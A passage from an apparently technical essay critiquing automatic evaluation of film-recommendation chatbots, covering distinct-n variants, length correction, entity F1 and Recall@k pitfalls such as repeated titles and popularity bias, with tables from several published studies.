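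We can't tell from KBRD's scores which version Chen and colleagues used. If the 0.45 is per token, well over half of KBRD's 4-grams were different from one another, which is hard to reconcile with the three replies above. But three replies out of thousands are too few to rule out the per-token version.

Even a shared definition wouldn't make these tables comparable. The ReDial system scores 0.13 in one paper and 0.24 in another. Transformer scores well above ReDial in the KBRD and KECRS papers and below it in the other three. This may be partly because the Transformer in the KBRD paper had a recommender, which could supply film titles, while the later papers describe a Transformer without one.

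None of the tables gives the average length of the generated replies, so readers can't convert scores from one definition to the other. The safest comparison is between systems that one team ran and scored with the same script. This excludes rows copied from earlier papers, even when they appear in the same table.

### Film titles and the size of the test set

A chatbot can get a respectable score by repeating one sentence with different film titles. Suppose it writes "Have you seen X?" 1,000 times and names 500 different films. "Have you" and "you seen" are two 2-grams, and each title adds two more, one with the word before it and one with the question mark. That makes 1,002 different 2-grams in 5,000 tokens, or 0.20 per token. The 1,000 ten-word replies in the invented example get the same score, though their wording might vary a good deal.

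Replacing every title with the same placeholder leaves only four distinct 2-grams and lowers the score to 0.0008. The HGCRS team scores its replies this way. KERL's text generator also writes placeholders, which its recommender then fills with films, so its score depends heavily on whether it is computed before or after that step.

RecInDial names an item in 43.5 percent of its replies. DialoGPT, the general chatbot it builds on, does so in 15.9 percent after training on the same conversations. RecInDial also has a higher distinct-4, at 0.598 against 0.486. Some of that gain presumably comes from the additional titles it names.

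*KECRS* offers a more direct test. Its training rewards the system for mentioning entities connected with the recommended film, such as actors or genres. With this reward, the average number of entities per reply rose from 0.20 to 0.34, and distinct-4 rose from 0.87 to 1.23. The replies may also have become longer, which alone would raise a score computed per reply. Mentioning a relevant actor often improves a reply, but mentioning an irrelevant one would raise distinct-n just as much.

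The number of test cases also matters, because a system's early replies are mostly new and later ones repeat them more and more. In the hand count, KBRD's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 over three replies, and its per-reply score fell from 11 to 6.3. Both versions therefore give higher scores on smaller test sets, which is a problem because teams clean ReDial differently.

Comparisons between datasets are even less reliable. In the KERL paper, Transformer's distinct-4 is 0.137 on ReDial and 3.582 on INSPIRED, 26 times as high. KERL's own score rises from 1.919 to 6.655. The paper attributes the increase to the longer replies in INSPIRED, which do raise a score calculated per reply. But INSPIRED also has less than a tenth as many dialogues as ReDial, so a system has much less opportunity to repeat itself on its test set. The higher scores therefore don't show that the same chatbots are many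 times more inventive on INSPIRED.

### Changing the search instead of the model

A trained language model needs a procedure for choosing words. One such procedure, beam search, builds a reply token by token and keeps the few most probable unfinished versions at each step. These versions often differ by only a word or two. Diverse beam search splits them into groups and lowers a word's score in one group if another group has just used it.

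Wang and colleagues ran both procedures on the same trained model, keeping four versions and, for the diverse search, splitting them into two groups.

| Measure, in percent | Ordinary beam search | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 35.8 | 45.7 |
| Distinct-3 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| Distinct-4 | 57.7 | 76.1 |
| BLEU-2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| BLEU-4 | 9.3 | 8.9 |

Distinct-2 rose by more than a quarter without any change to what the model had learned. For comparison, KGSF leads KBRD by only 2.6 points in the same table. A paper that tests a new model with diverse search against older models with ordinary search could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the search.

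The change also made the replies slightly more informative, according to two crowdworkers who rated 100 replies from each version on a scale from 0 to 2. The average for informativeness rose from 1.54 to 1.64, while fluency fell from 1.95 to 1.92 and coherence from 1.66 to 1.64. These differences are small compared with the increase in distinct-n.

Wang and colleagues also varied the length penalty, a setting that makes the search prefer longer or shorter replies. Longer replies scored higher on distinct-2, which they attribute to the extra room for different tokens. They point out that longer replies aren't necessarily better and recommend adding other measures, including human ratings.

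This is further evidence that they divided by replies, since dividing by tokens normally has the opposite effect. In the same year, Liu and colleagues criticised distinct-n for penalising long replies. Both complaints are right, because they apply to different definitions of distinct-n.

### Correcting for length

Liu and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 sentences from film subtitles, with all the sentences in a set the same length. Distinct-1 per token fell sharply as the sentences got longer. The same happened when they drew words from a fixed artificial distribution, so a change in the underlying variety couldn't have caused the fall.

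Psychologists had run into this problem decades earlier, when they used the same ratio to study the speech of children with communication disorders. The ratio fell as a child spoke more, because every word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the count of different words.

Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the number of tokens with the number of different words one would expect in a text of that size. Suppose the vocabulary has V words and a program draws C tokens at random, with every word equally likely. The chance of missing a particular word in one draw is (V − 1)/V, so the chance of missing it in all C draws is ((V − 1)/V)^C. One minus this is the chance that the word appears at least once. Adding that up over all V words gives the expected number of different words:

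E[N] = V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

The expectation-adjusted distinct score is N / E[N], where N is the number of different words the system actually used.

They suggest setting V, the vocabulary size, to 30,522, as in the language model BERT. For 1,000 replies of 10 words, C is 10,000 and the divisor, the expected number of distinct words, is about 8,530. For replies of 20 words, C is 20,000 and the divisor is about 14,670. Doubling the text multiplies the divisor by 1.72 instead of 2, so longer replies lower the score less. As C grows very large, the divisor approaches V.

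Real speakers don't use all words equally often. An exact expectation would require the probability that each word never appears in the output, which is impractical to calculate and differs between kinds of text. Liu and colleagues assume that the true expectation grows roughly in proportion to the simplified one.

Their evidence comes from ten methods for generating varied replies, tested on DailyDialog and on film subtitles. Crowdworkers compared sets of 15 replies and rated how diverse each set was. The table gives the correlations across the ten methods.

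| Dataset | Correlation | Distinct-1 per token | Expectation-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DailyDialog | Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DailyDialog | Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Film subtitles | Pearson | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Film subtitles | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Film subtitles | Kendall | 0.51 | 0.56 |

One pair of methods shows the correction working as intended. Both had a distinct-1 of 2.35 percent on DailyDialog, but one averaged 9.93 words per reply and the other 8.67. The method with longer replies had the higher adjusted score, 5.23 against 4.80, and raters also scored it higher, 5.35 against 5.08.

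The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, though. Raters were told not to count different words, because new words are harder to add in a longer sentence. This asks them to adjust for length, much as the formula does. The result also depends heavily on one method, AdaLab, which comes first on DailyDialog under both versions and in the human ratings. Without it, the published figures give Pearson correlations of only about 0.34 for the original score and 0.40 for the adjusted one.

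The correction also fails on some kinds of text, such as Twitter messages, where the adjusted score still fell as replies got longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that Twitter's length limit makes people pack more variety into few words. They advise researchers to first check how the score changes with length on their own training data. This check is also worthwhile for ReDial, because its messages are short and hurried.

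For recommendation chatbots, a bigger obstacle is that papers mostly report distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4, while the experiments with raters covered only single words. The obvious extension treats every possible pair of words as a vocabulary entry, which gives about 930 million pairs for a vocabulary of 30,522 words. The expected number of different pairs in 10,000 draws is then practically 10,000, so the divisor is the ordinary count again and the correction disappears.

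*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared the adjusted score with human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models. The score's correlations with originality, surprise and value were weak, negative and not statistically significant. This is evidence against treating a wider vocabulary as a sign of quality. It doesn't refute the correction, because creativity in a story isn't the same as variety across a chatbot's replies.

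The correction has also added to the confusion over names. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, has a "distinct" measure in its code library that calculates the adjusted score by default and offers the original as an option. The user must also supply the vocabulary size. A paper that uses this measure should state which score it reports and what vocabulary size it used.

### Collapse, and the missing human score

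Distinct-n is good at detecting a system that repeats a few stock replies. A chatbot that answers "I haven't seen that one." 1,000 times produces five different 2-grams in 6,000 tokens. It scores 0.0008 per token or 0.005 per reply, so the problem is obvious under either definition. Real systems can come close to this. DeepCRS produced only 46 different sentences in 399 replies.

BLEU can miss such a collapse. Wang and colleagues also trained their model without the usual pretraining on books and Wikipedia. With ordinary beam search, BLEU-2 fell only from 19.1 to 18.6 percent, while distinct-2 fell from 35.8 to 8.5 percent. They attribute this to the model overfitting the small dataset and producing simple replies.

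Higher scores are much harder to interpret. People who recommend films also write "Have you seen" repeatedly, and there is no reason for a chatbot to avoid it. A chatbot can be too repetitive, but it can also vary its wording more than any sensible person would, like the scrambled replies that scored higher than the human. Without knowing how people score on the same test, a reader can't tell whether a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 makes a chatbot's wording more or less like normal conversation.

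None of the five chatbot papers in the comparison reports distinct-n for the human recommenders' replies, although two include those replies in their human ratings. This is odd because the replies are already in the test set and scoring them takes seconds. For the scores to be comparable, researchers would have to use the same test cases for the chatbot and the humans and treat titles in their replies the same way.

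A comparison between the chatbot and humans would also have to account for length. A simple way is to shuffle each set of replies and count the different n-grams in the same number of tokens from each, say the first 10,000. Every version of distinct-n that divides by tokens, including the expectation-adjusted score, then has the same divisor for both sets, so the scores differ only if the number of different n-grams does.

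## Entity F1: whether the reply names the same things

BLEU and distinct-n treat a film title like any other token, although it is often the part that matters most to the user. Entity F1 compares only the names in a reply with those in the reference reply. Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) used it in *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* to score an assistant for car drivers, and later work cites that paper for the measure.

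### From names to a score

The scoring program finds the names in both replies and maps different ways of writing a name to one standard form. In the car assistant data, for example, "20 Main Street" becomes "Pizza My Heart address". It then counts the names the two replies share, adds up the counts over the whole test set and computes F1 from the totals.

If the chatbot's replies contain A names, the reference replies contain B names and M of them match, precision is M/A and recall is M/B. Their harmonic mean simplifies to:

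entity F1 = 2M / (A + B)

Suppose a human recommender writes "Have you seen *The Ring*? It's great horror, and Naomi Watts is in it." The chatbot writes "If you want a horror movie, try *The Ring* (2002) or *Halloween* (1978)." The scoring program has to treat "*The Ring*" and "*The Ring* (2002)" as the same film. Two entities then match (*The Ring* and horror), *Halloween* is extra and Naomi Watts is missing. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is also 2/3, or about 0.67.

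If the human and the chatbot each name one film in a second turn, but not the same one, the totals become M = 2, A = 4 and B = 4, and F1 falls to 0.50. Scoring each reply separately and averaging the results would give (0.67 + 0) / 2, or 0.33. Pooling the counts gives a higher score here because the better reply also contains more names.

Averages also need a rule for turns in which neither side names anything. If both replies to a goodbye are "Enjoy the film!", precision and recall are both 0/0. Such a turn adds nothing to the pooled counts, but it can move an average a long way:

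| Method | First two turns | With the goodbye added |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled counts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average, empty turn scores 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Average, empty turn scores 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Average, empty turn left out | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Programs differ in how they score a turn in which the human named nothing. A scoring script hosted on Hugging Face gives 0 when both texts are empty, though according to a comment in its code, two question-answering benchmarks give 1. *Flexible End-to-End Dialogue System for Knowledge Grounded Conversation* (2017) leaves out every turn in which the human named nothing. If the chatbot answers the goodbye by recommending another film, the pooled F1 in the example drops to 4/9, or 0.44, but a program that skips the turn still reports 0.50.

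The usual version also counts each name only once per reply, so it doesn't penalize repetition. *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs* (2021), which presents an assistant called CDNet, gives an example in which the human reply lists two appointments, "one on the 8th at 11am and one on wednesday at 11am", and the system replies "your appointment is on 8th on 8th on 8th and on 8th". The system's reply contains one of the three distinct values in the human reply and no wrong ones, so its precision is perfect and its F1 is 0.50. The paper proposes counting every occurrence. Each reply then has four values, with only one match between them, and F1 drops to 0.25.

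Counting repeats also changes published rankings. Among five systems tested on the car dialogues, DFNet fell from second place to fourth, and GLMP rose from fourth to second.

### The in-car assistant

Eric and colleagues collected 3,031 short dialogues about appointments, the weather and nearby places. In each, one crowdworker played a driver and another played the car's assistant. Only the assistant could see a small table of facts, such as a calendar with times and guests, and a useful reply usually had to include a fact from it.

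Eric and colleagues compared several systems on 304 test dialogues. The rule-based system searches the driver's message for keywords, looks up the answer and fills in a ready-made sentence. Copy Net learns from recorded dialogues and can copy names from the conversation, but it has no access to the table. The key-value retrieval network, their own system, learns both to write replies and to pick values from the table. The basic network is the same system without the table. The researchers also asked a second group of crowdworkers to write the assistant's replies at the same points in the dialogues, and scored these replies the same way as the systems' replies.

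| Source of the replies | Entity F1 | BLEU | Calendar | Weather | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of humans | 60.7 | 13.5 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| Key-value retrieval network | 48.0 | 13.2 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Rule-based system | 43.8 | 6.6 | 61.3 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Copy Net | 37.0 | 11.0 | 28.1 | 50.1 | 28.4 |
| Basic network | 30.0 | 10.2 | 30.0 | 42.4 | 17.9 |

The last three columns break entity F1 down by subject. All scores are out of 100.

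The best system scores almost the same as the humans on BLEU but 12.7 points lower on entity F1, with most of the gap in weather and navigation. Access to the table raised entity F1 from 30.0 to 48.0 but BLEU by only 3 points.

Eric and colleagues treat the human score of 60.7 as an upper limit for systems, but strictly speaking it measures how far two groups of people agree. Even with a small table of facts to draw on, the two groups often mentioned different things.

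In the live test, crowdworkers played the driver in 120 scenarios, chatting with each of three systems and with another person. After each chat, they rated their partner from 1 to 5. In a separate test, workers rated the systems' replies to 80 recorded dialogues.

| Source of the replies | Live: fluent | Live: cooperative | Live: humanlike | Recorded: correct | Recorded: appropriate | Recorded: humanlike |
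|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 3.20 | 3.39 | 2.87 | 3.96 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Copy Net | 2.33 | 2.42 | 2.02 | 3.52 | 3.63 | 3.56 |
| Key-value retrieval network | 3.36 | 3.43 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| Human | 3.98 | 3.95 | 4.04 | – | – | – |

In the live chats, humans scored highest on all three ratings, followed by the retrieval network, the rule-based system and Copy Net. Entity F1 gives the same order. Copy Net scores well above the rule-based system on BLEU, but the drivers rated it about 0.9 points lower on every question.

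The ratings of recorded dialogues agree less clearly with BLEU and entity F1. The three systems rank in the same order on appropriateness as on BLEU, but their average ratings lie between 3.57 and 3.64, so the order could easily be due to chance. Raters put the rule-based system first for correctness, though it ranks first on neither BLEU nor entity F1. They put Copy Net last, which matches its rank on entity F1.

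Whether a measure agrees with people depends partly on what researchers ask them. Correctness depends on names and facts, while a reply can seem appropriate because of its wording. But the question doesn't explain every difference. Both tests asked how humanlike the system was, and Copy Net came last in the live chats but first on the recordings. Eric and colleagues trust the live results more, since real users say things that the recordings don't contain. Drivers in the live chats also needed answers, which Copy Net couldn't look up.

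With only three systems, an unrelated measure would put them in the right order one time in six. Two later studies give entity F1 some support. In the CDNet study, two judges rated how useful each reply was, given the conversation and the database, in 75 dialogues from each of three collections. Entity F1 with repeats counted put the three systems compared in the same order as the judges on all three collections, although one of the gaps was only 0.1 points. BLEU didn't match the judges' order on any of them. On MultiWOZ, a collection of travel dialogues, CDNet had the lowest BLEU of the three (11.9, against 13.6 and 14.6) and the highest rating.

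*Deep Conversational Recommender in Travel* (Liao, Takanobu and colleagues, 2019) also uses MultiWOZ, for a chatbot that recommends hotels, restaurants and sights. It reports "entity accuracy", which compares the names in each reply with those in the reference, using a fixed list of places. The paper's own system came first on both entity accuracy and BLEU. TopicRNN came second on BLEU, and Mem2Seq came second on entity accuracy. Five raters found TopicRNN more fluent (3.64 against 3.04 out of 5), but they found Mem2Seq more informative (3.06 against 2.78) and ranked it higher overall.

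Liao and colleagues attribute Mem2Seq's entity accuracy to its ability to copy from the conversation, because places mentioned once tend to be mentioned again. A system can therefore score higher on such a measure by repeating the hotel under discussion, much as repeated films inflate Recall@k on ReDial.

### Which "F1" a paper means

"F1" in a paper on recommendation chatbots may not mean entity F1. ParlAI, a toolkit for dialogue research, uses the name for overlap in single words, as its *Understanding and adding metrics* explains. Code on Hugging Face adapted from ParlAI lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles before comparing words.

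In the running example, the human recommended *Happy Death Day*, the baseline recommended *It* and KBRD recommended *Halloween*. After this clean-up, the human's reference reply has 12 words, the baseline's reply has 5 and KBRD's has 10. The baseline's reply shares "you" and "2017" with the reference, while KBRD's shares "I", "like", "movies" and "you". Their word-level F1 scores are 0.24 and 0.36, although neither reply names the human's film.

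| Measure | Baseline | KBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Entity F1, films only | 0 | 0 |
| Entity F1, films and genres, "scary" treated as horror | 0 | 0.50 |
| Entity F1, films and genres, "scary" overlooked | 0 | 0 |
| Films and genres named per reply | 1 | 2 |
| Share of replies that name a film | 100% | 100% |

*Towards Conversational Recommendation over Multi-Type Dialogs* (2020), on a set of Chinese recommendation dialogues, and *DuRecDial 2.0* (2021), on its bilingual successor, each report two kinds of F1. One scores the text, alongside BLEU, and is probably word-level. The other, knowledge F1, covers facts as well as names. *RecUserSim* lists F1, with recall and hit rate, as a measure of the recommended items rather than the text.

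"Entity accuracy" has no fixed definition either. *Flexible End-to-End Dialogue System for Knowledge Grounded Conversation* uses it to mean precision, the share of the names the system gives that are correct. The definition by Liao and colleagues doesn't specify whether extra names lower the score.

*BARCOR* reports an "Item-F1" of 71.7 percent for its chatbot and describes it as a check on how accurately the system recommends, judged against the reference replies. But the chatbot's Recall@1 is 2.5 percent, which means it ranks the human's film first in about one case in 40. It could hardly reach an F1 above 70 by naming the right films. *BARCOR* replaces recommended films with a placeholder in the training replies, and Item-F1 probably compares the placeholders. If so, it measures whether the chatbot recommends any film when the human does.

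Knowing whether a chatbot recommends a film when the reference reply does is useful, but a high F1 on this measure is easy to get. If half of the reference replies contained a film, a chatbot that recommended one in every reply would have a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 67 percent. BARCOR reports an F1 of 58.8 percent for KBRD and 62.6 percent for KGSF.

Other measures count names without checking them. The item ratio is the share of replies that contain an item, and BARCOR's average item number is the number of items per reply. In the KECRS paper, Zhang and colleagues count all entities per reply. A chatbot that ended every message with "Have you seen *Black Panther*?" would have an item ratio of 100 percent.

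The KERL paper, *Knowledge Graphs and Pre-trained Language Models enhanced Representation Learning*, reports a less extreme case. On ReDial, the chatbot UniCRS names an item in 52.6 percent of its replies, compared with 33.6 percent for another system, C²-CRS. But human raters scored UniCRS lower for informativeness, giving it 1.15 out of 2 and C²-CRS 1.45. They found that UniCRS often wrote template-like replies with little about the film.

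The closest measure to entity F1 in these papers is a stricter Recall@k. In the *RecInDial* paper, Wang and colleagues check whether the film the human named appears in the finished reply. KGSF ranks that film first in 3.9 percent of cases, but its reply contains the film in only 0.9 percent. This measure is much like entity recall for films alone, so an extra wrong title does not lower the score.

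Entity F1 may be rare partly because it is missing from a toolkit researchers use. *CRSLab* (2021), which presents the toolkit behind the comparisons in the COLA and KERL papers, lists BLEU, distinct-n and several scores for ranked lists among the built-in measures, but no F1 of any kind. The only automatic measures Lin and colleagues use in the COLA paper are of these kinds, plus perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the recorded text.

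Research on task assistants has continued to use entity F1. *Retrieval-Generation Alignment for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2023) reports it alongside BLEU on three datasets, including the car dialogues. Two of these datasets have combined databases of 223 and 112 entities, far fewer than the number of films in ReDial.

### Finding the names in talk about films

Entity F1 depends on a program that finds names and matches each one to a database entry, a task called entity linking. The program's mistakes can change the score. If the chatbot in the first example had written "*Ring*" instead of "*The Ring*" and the program missed the title, F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.40. If the program matched the title to the Japanese *Ring* (1998), F1 would fall to 0.33, because the wrong film would also be counted.

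The database also limits which films can be scored. By BARCOR's count, the version of DBpedia that KGSF uses covers 88.2 percent of the films in ReDial, while BARCOR's own film database covers 99.7 percent. A scoring program that used KGSF's version couldn't recognise about 12 percent of the films, even if the chatbot and the human both named them. The effect on the score could be smaller, since the missing films may be ones that people seldom mention.

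Film titles are easier to identify than other names, because most are already marked in ReDial's reference replies and many chatbots insert theirs from a fixed list. The program has to search the text for actors and genres. If a chatbot writes titles as ordinary words, the program has to search for those too, and determine, for instance, whether "it was good" refers to the film *It*. In the running example, KBRD's score depends entirely on whether the program counts "scary movies" as a mention of horror.

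People also refer to films without naming them properly. In a ReDial conversation that Wang and colleagues reprint, the user has seen the 1990 version of *It* but not the 2017 one. The human recommender says "you should watch the new one" and then suggests *The Last Exorcism*. A program that looks for titles finds only *The Last Exorcism*, so a chatbot that recommended *It* (2017) by name at that point would match the human's recommendation but score zero. Another human recommender asks "Tuesday 13, you like?", probably meaning *Friday the 13th*. A linking program might well find no film there.

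### What counts as a match

Even with perfect linking, entity F1 doesn't depend on what a reply says about the things it names. If the human writes "Try *The Ring*", the chatbot scores 1 whether it replies "I hated *The Ring*" or "Have you seen *The Ring*?"

Entity F1 also gives every name the same weight. The human in the first example named *The Ring*, horror and Naomi Watts. A chatbot that replies "Naomi Watts is also in *Funny Games*, if you like horror" matches two names out of three and scores 0.67, the same as the reply that recommended *The Ring* and *Halloween*. A chatbot that asks "Have you seen *The Ring*?" names the right film and nothing else, but scores only 0.50 because it leaves out the actor and the genre.

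Researchers can avoid this by scoring films separately from actors and genres. The film score alone leaves out some of what makes a recommendation informative, so it makes sense to report both scores. Precision and recall are also more useful when reported separately, because a chatbot that rarely names anything can have the same F1 as one that names too much.

In an example from the BARCOR paper, a user with a date that evening asks for something like *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*. The human recommender suggests *10 Things I Hate About You*. KBRD replies that it hasn't seen "that one" yet, KGSF recommends *Love Actually*, and BARCOR writes "*50 First Dates* (2004) is a good romantic comedy with Adam Sandler."

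None of the three replies names the human's film, so each scores zero on its own. In a pooled score, however, KBRD's reply adds no names, KGSF's adds one wrong name, and BARCOR's adds three: the film, the genre and the actor. A chatbot can therefore lower its entity F1 by telling the user more about its suggestion. If only films counted, BARCOR would tie with KGSF, but both would still do worse than KBRD, which recommended nothing, because they named a different romantic comedy from the human's.

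## Scoring a reply when many items would have been right

BARCOR lost points for its romantic comedy because one crowdworker had named a different one. This can happen almost any time a chatbot makes a recommendation. Many films would suit the user, but the recorded conversation usually contains only one. In ReDial, more than 80 percent of test cases have a single film as the right answer.

*Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who wants a film like *Super Troopers*, a comedy about police officers. The human recommender suggested *Police Academy*. ChatGPT listed *Beerfest*, *The Other Guys*, *Hot Fuzz* and others, some of which share creators or actors with *Super Troopers*, and scored zero. Another user asked only for something to watch with friends. ChatGPT suggested ten films, including *The Hangover* and *Bridesmaids*,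 but the recorded answer was *Black Panther*. Two annotators checked 100 of ChatGPT's failures in conversations of fewer than three turns and found the user's preference ambiguous in 51 of them.

### What a perfect system would score

Suppose 20 films would suit a user equally well and the human recommender picked one at random. A system that always names one of the 20 will match the human's choice 5 percent of the time. The best published Recall@1 scores on ReDial are also around 5 percent. So nobody knows how far those systems are from the highest possible score, though the similar figures don't show that they are perfect.

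People don't choose evenly, of course. Let p_i be the probability that a human names film i at this point in the conversation, and q_i the probability that the system names it. If the two choose independently, then:

expected match rate = p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 + p_3q_3 + …

The system's score is an average of the human probabilities, weighted by how often the system names each film. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the system gets the highest score by always naming the film that people name most often.

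Suppose people name one well-known film 24 percent of the time and each of 19 other equally suitable films 4 percent of the time.

| How the system chooses | Expected match rate |
|---|---|
| Always the well-known film | 24% |
| With the same probabilities as people | 8.8% |
| Evenly among all 20 | 5% |
| Evenly among the 19 others | 4% |

All four systems recommend only suitable films, but the one that gives everybody the same answer scores almost three times as high as the one that chooses exactly as people do. The same applies to ranked lists, where a list of ten films scores highest if it contains the ten that people name most often.

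The probabilities depend on the conversation, though. The most common answer to "I like scary films" differs from the most common answer to a request for a musical, so a system still has to use what the user wrote. A system gains most from naming famous films when the user has revealed little. Users often reveal little in ReDial, where many crowdworkers had no particular wish. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (He, Steck and colleagues, 2023) quotes one who answered a question about preferences with "Whatever Whatever I'm open to any suggestion."

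### Whether popular films win in practice

The simplest baseline ignores the conversation and always lists the films named most often in the training data. In the *RecInDial* paper, Wang and colleagues found that this baseline ranks the human's film first less often than the recommenders of three trained chatbots do. Always putting the same film first would rarely match the human's choice, because even the most common film, *Avengers: Infinity War*, accounts for only about 2 percent of ReDial's reference items.

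*Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent language models on ReDial. The models had to choose from 250 films similar to those the user liked. The accuracy score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a correct film is nearer the top of a list of ten. Popularity is how often, on average, the listed films occur in the training data. EASE is a conventional recommender that learns which films the same people like.

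| System | NDCG@10 | Popularity | Share of catalogue recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 0.039 | 108 | 5% |
| EASE | 0.094 | 60 | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.134 | 37 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.150 | 43 | 26% |

The most accurate systems recommend less popular films than EASE does, so popularity alone doesn't make a system accurate. But when the researchers let the models name any film, all ten models tested both ways named more popular films and scored higher, as the formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.6, popularity rose from 43 to 52 and accuracy from 0.150 to 0.293. Some of this gain must have come from the wider choice, because the list of 250 contained only 29 percent of the right films on average. Qwen2.5-7B chose the most popular films of the ten models, at 58, but its accuracy was only 0.062.

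Results for older systems are just as mixed. In *Improving Conversational Recommendation Systems via Bias Analysis and Language-Model-Enhanced Data Augmentation*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2023) calculated a popularity score from the share of popular films in each list and their positions. KGSF was the most accurate of four systems and had a somewhat higher popularity score than KBRD (0.138 against 0.124). They concluded that slightly favouring popular films may help. However, the recommender released with ReDial strongly favoured them and had the human's film in its top ten only 0.3 percent of the time. Adding training dialogues about less popular films raised this to as much as 2.2 percent.

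Systems do worst on rare films. RecInDial finds films with more than 100 mentions in ReDial far more often than those with fewer than ten, although the rare ones make up 5,467 of the 6,924 films. One reason is that the training dialogues mention only 73 percent of the catalogue, which leaves systems little to learn from. The pattern also appears outside ReDial. In *Towards Fair Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022), a system called CRM recommends items that are on average almost eight times as popular as those it can choose from.

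A chatbot can also be repetitive for reasons unrelated to the score. He et al. found that *The Shawshank Redemption* made up about 5 percent of GPT-4's recommendations on ReDial, more than twice the share of any film in the reference replies. It was also among the films GPT-4 recommended most often on a separate collection of Reddit conversations. GPT-4 hadn't been trained specifically on either dataset, so the repetition probably came from its general training text.

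The formula describes a real incentive, but its effect on ReDial seems moderate. A system scores best by naming the obvious film for each request, so it has to identify the request first.

### Films that have already come up

A film that someone has just mentioned is an especially obvious choice. He et al. found that copying titles mentioned earlier, a rule Kostric and Balog also tried, beat most trained systems under the usual scoring. When they counted only films new to the conversation, the number of correct first choices fell by more than 60 percent on average. Repeats occur in about 12 percent of ReDial's test turns and make up more than 15 percent of the reference items in INSPIRED.

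Most of these repeats probably aren't recommendations. In one conversation, the recommender suggests *Terminator* and mentions it again later while discussing it with the user. The usual test treats the later mention as a new recommendation, so a chatbot that suggests *Terminator* a second time gets full credit.

Removing repeats changes which kind of system appears best. With the standard test, Wang, Tang and colleagues reported a Recall@1 of 5.0 percent for UniCRS, which was trained on ReDial, and 3.4 percent for ChatGPT, which was not. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Labels*, removed repeats and got 3.5 percent for UniCRS and 3.6 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the earlier test. The two teams used different code, so repeats may not explain the whole change. UniCRS also kept its lead in Recall@10, at 19.6 percent against 16.3 percent. When He and colleagues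 retrained the older systems without repeats, the GPT models scored higher than those systems on both Recall@1 and Recall@5.

The order of KBRD and KGSF is less informative. KGSF leads by 3.9 to 3.1 percent in *RecInDial*, but the two are almost level, at 1.4 and 1.5 percent, in *BARCOR*, which excludes repeats. The repeats seem to explain this difference, but it may have another cause, because Kostric and Balog found that Recall@1 is highly sensitive to implementation details.

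BARCOR credits the 2021 KECRS paper with pointing out the problem. Kostric and Balog say that most papers still include repeats, even some that acknowledge the problem.

### The film in the list and the film in the reply

All these recall scores come from a ranked list that the user never sees. KGSF's drop from 3.9 percent in the list to 0.9 percent in the reply is typical of the older chatbots in the *RecInDial* paper:

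| System | First in the ranked list | Named in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| ReDial system | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| KBRD | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| KGSF | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| RecInDial | – | 3.1% |

The three older chatbots list correct recommendations but leave around three quarters of them out of their replies. They even score below the popularity list, though that comparison is a little unfair because the popularity list has no text generator and always offers a film, while KBRD names one in only about 30 percent of its replies.

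*Learning Neural Templates for Recommender Dialogue System* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar measure, "Recall in Response". The paper's system, NTRD, first writes a sentence with an empty slot for the film and then chooses a film to fill it. NTRD names the human's film in 1.8 percent of cases, about twice KGSF's 0.9 percent. But it also names a film in 67 percent of its replies, against KGSF's 32 percent. Dividing each system's rate of naming the human's film by its rate of naming any film gives about 2.7 percent for NTRD and 2.8 percent for KGSF. This calculation is rough because the two rates may cover different sets of turns, but it suggests that NTRD gained mostly by naming films more often rather than by choosing them better.

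Both papers also report versions for k = 10 and k = 50, which use the films the system ranked most probable at the point where a title appears. A reply can therefore count as correct at k = 10 because of a film that ranked ninth and that the user never saw. Only the version for k = 1 scores what the chatbot wrote.

If every title becomes the same placeholder, BLEU and distinct-n measure only the wording and Recall@k measures only the list of films, so none of them shows whether the film fits the sentence. Suppose a chatbot writes "If you want a good laugh, try ___" and fills the slot with *The Exorcist*. If the human had recommended *The Exorcist* in different words, the chatbot would get full marks for the film, and its wording would get the same scores as if it had named a comedy.

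Liang and colleagues designed NTRD partly to avoid such mismatches, by letting words like "romantic" or "funny" in the sentence influence the choice of film. A BLEU score with placeholders couldn't show whether this works, so researchers have to score the finished reply or ask people to read it.

### Titles outside the catalogue

The older systems choose from a fixed list of films, but a general language model can write any title, including real films that are missing from the dataset and films that don't exist. *Rank-GRPO* (2025) gives the example of "The Divergent Series (2014)", which is a series rather than a single film.

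Invented films seem fairly rare. He et al. found about 95 percent of the titles from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in IMDb, compared with 82 percent for Baize, a smaller open model. The true shares are probably higher, because string matching misses titles that are spelled slightly differently.

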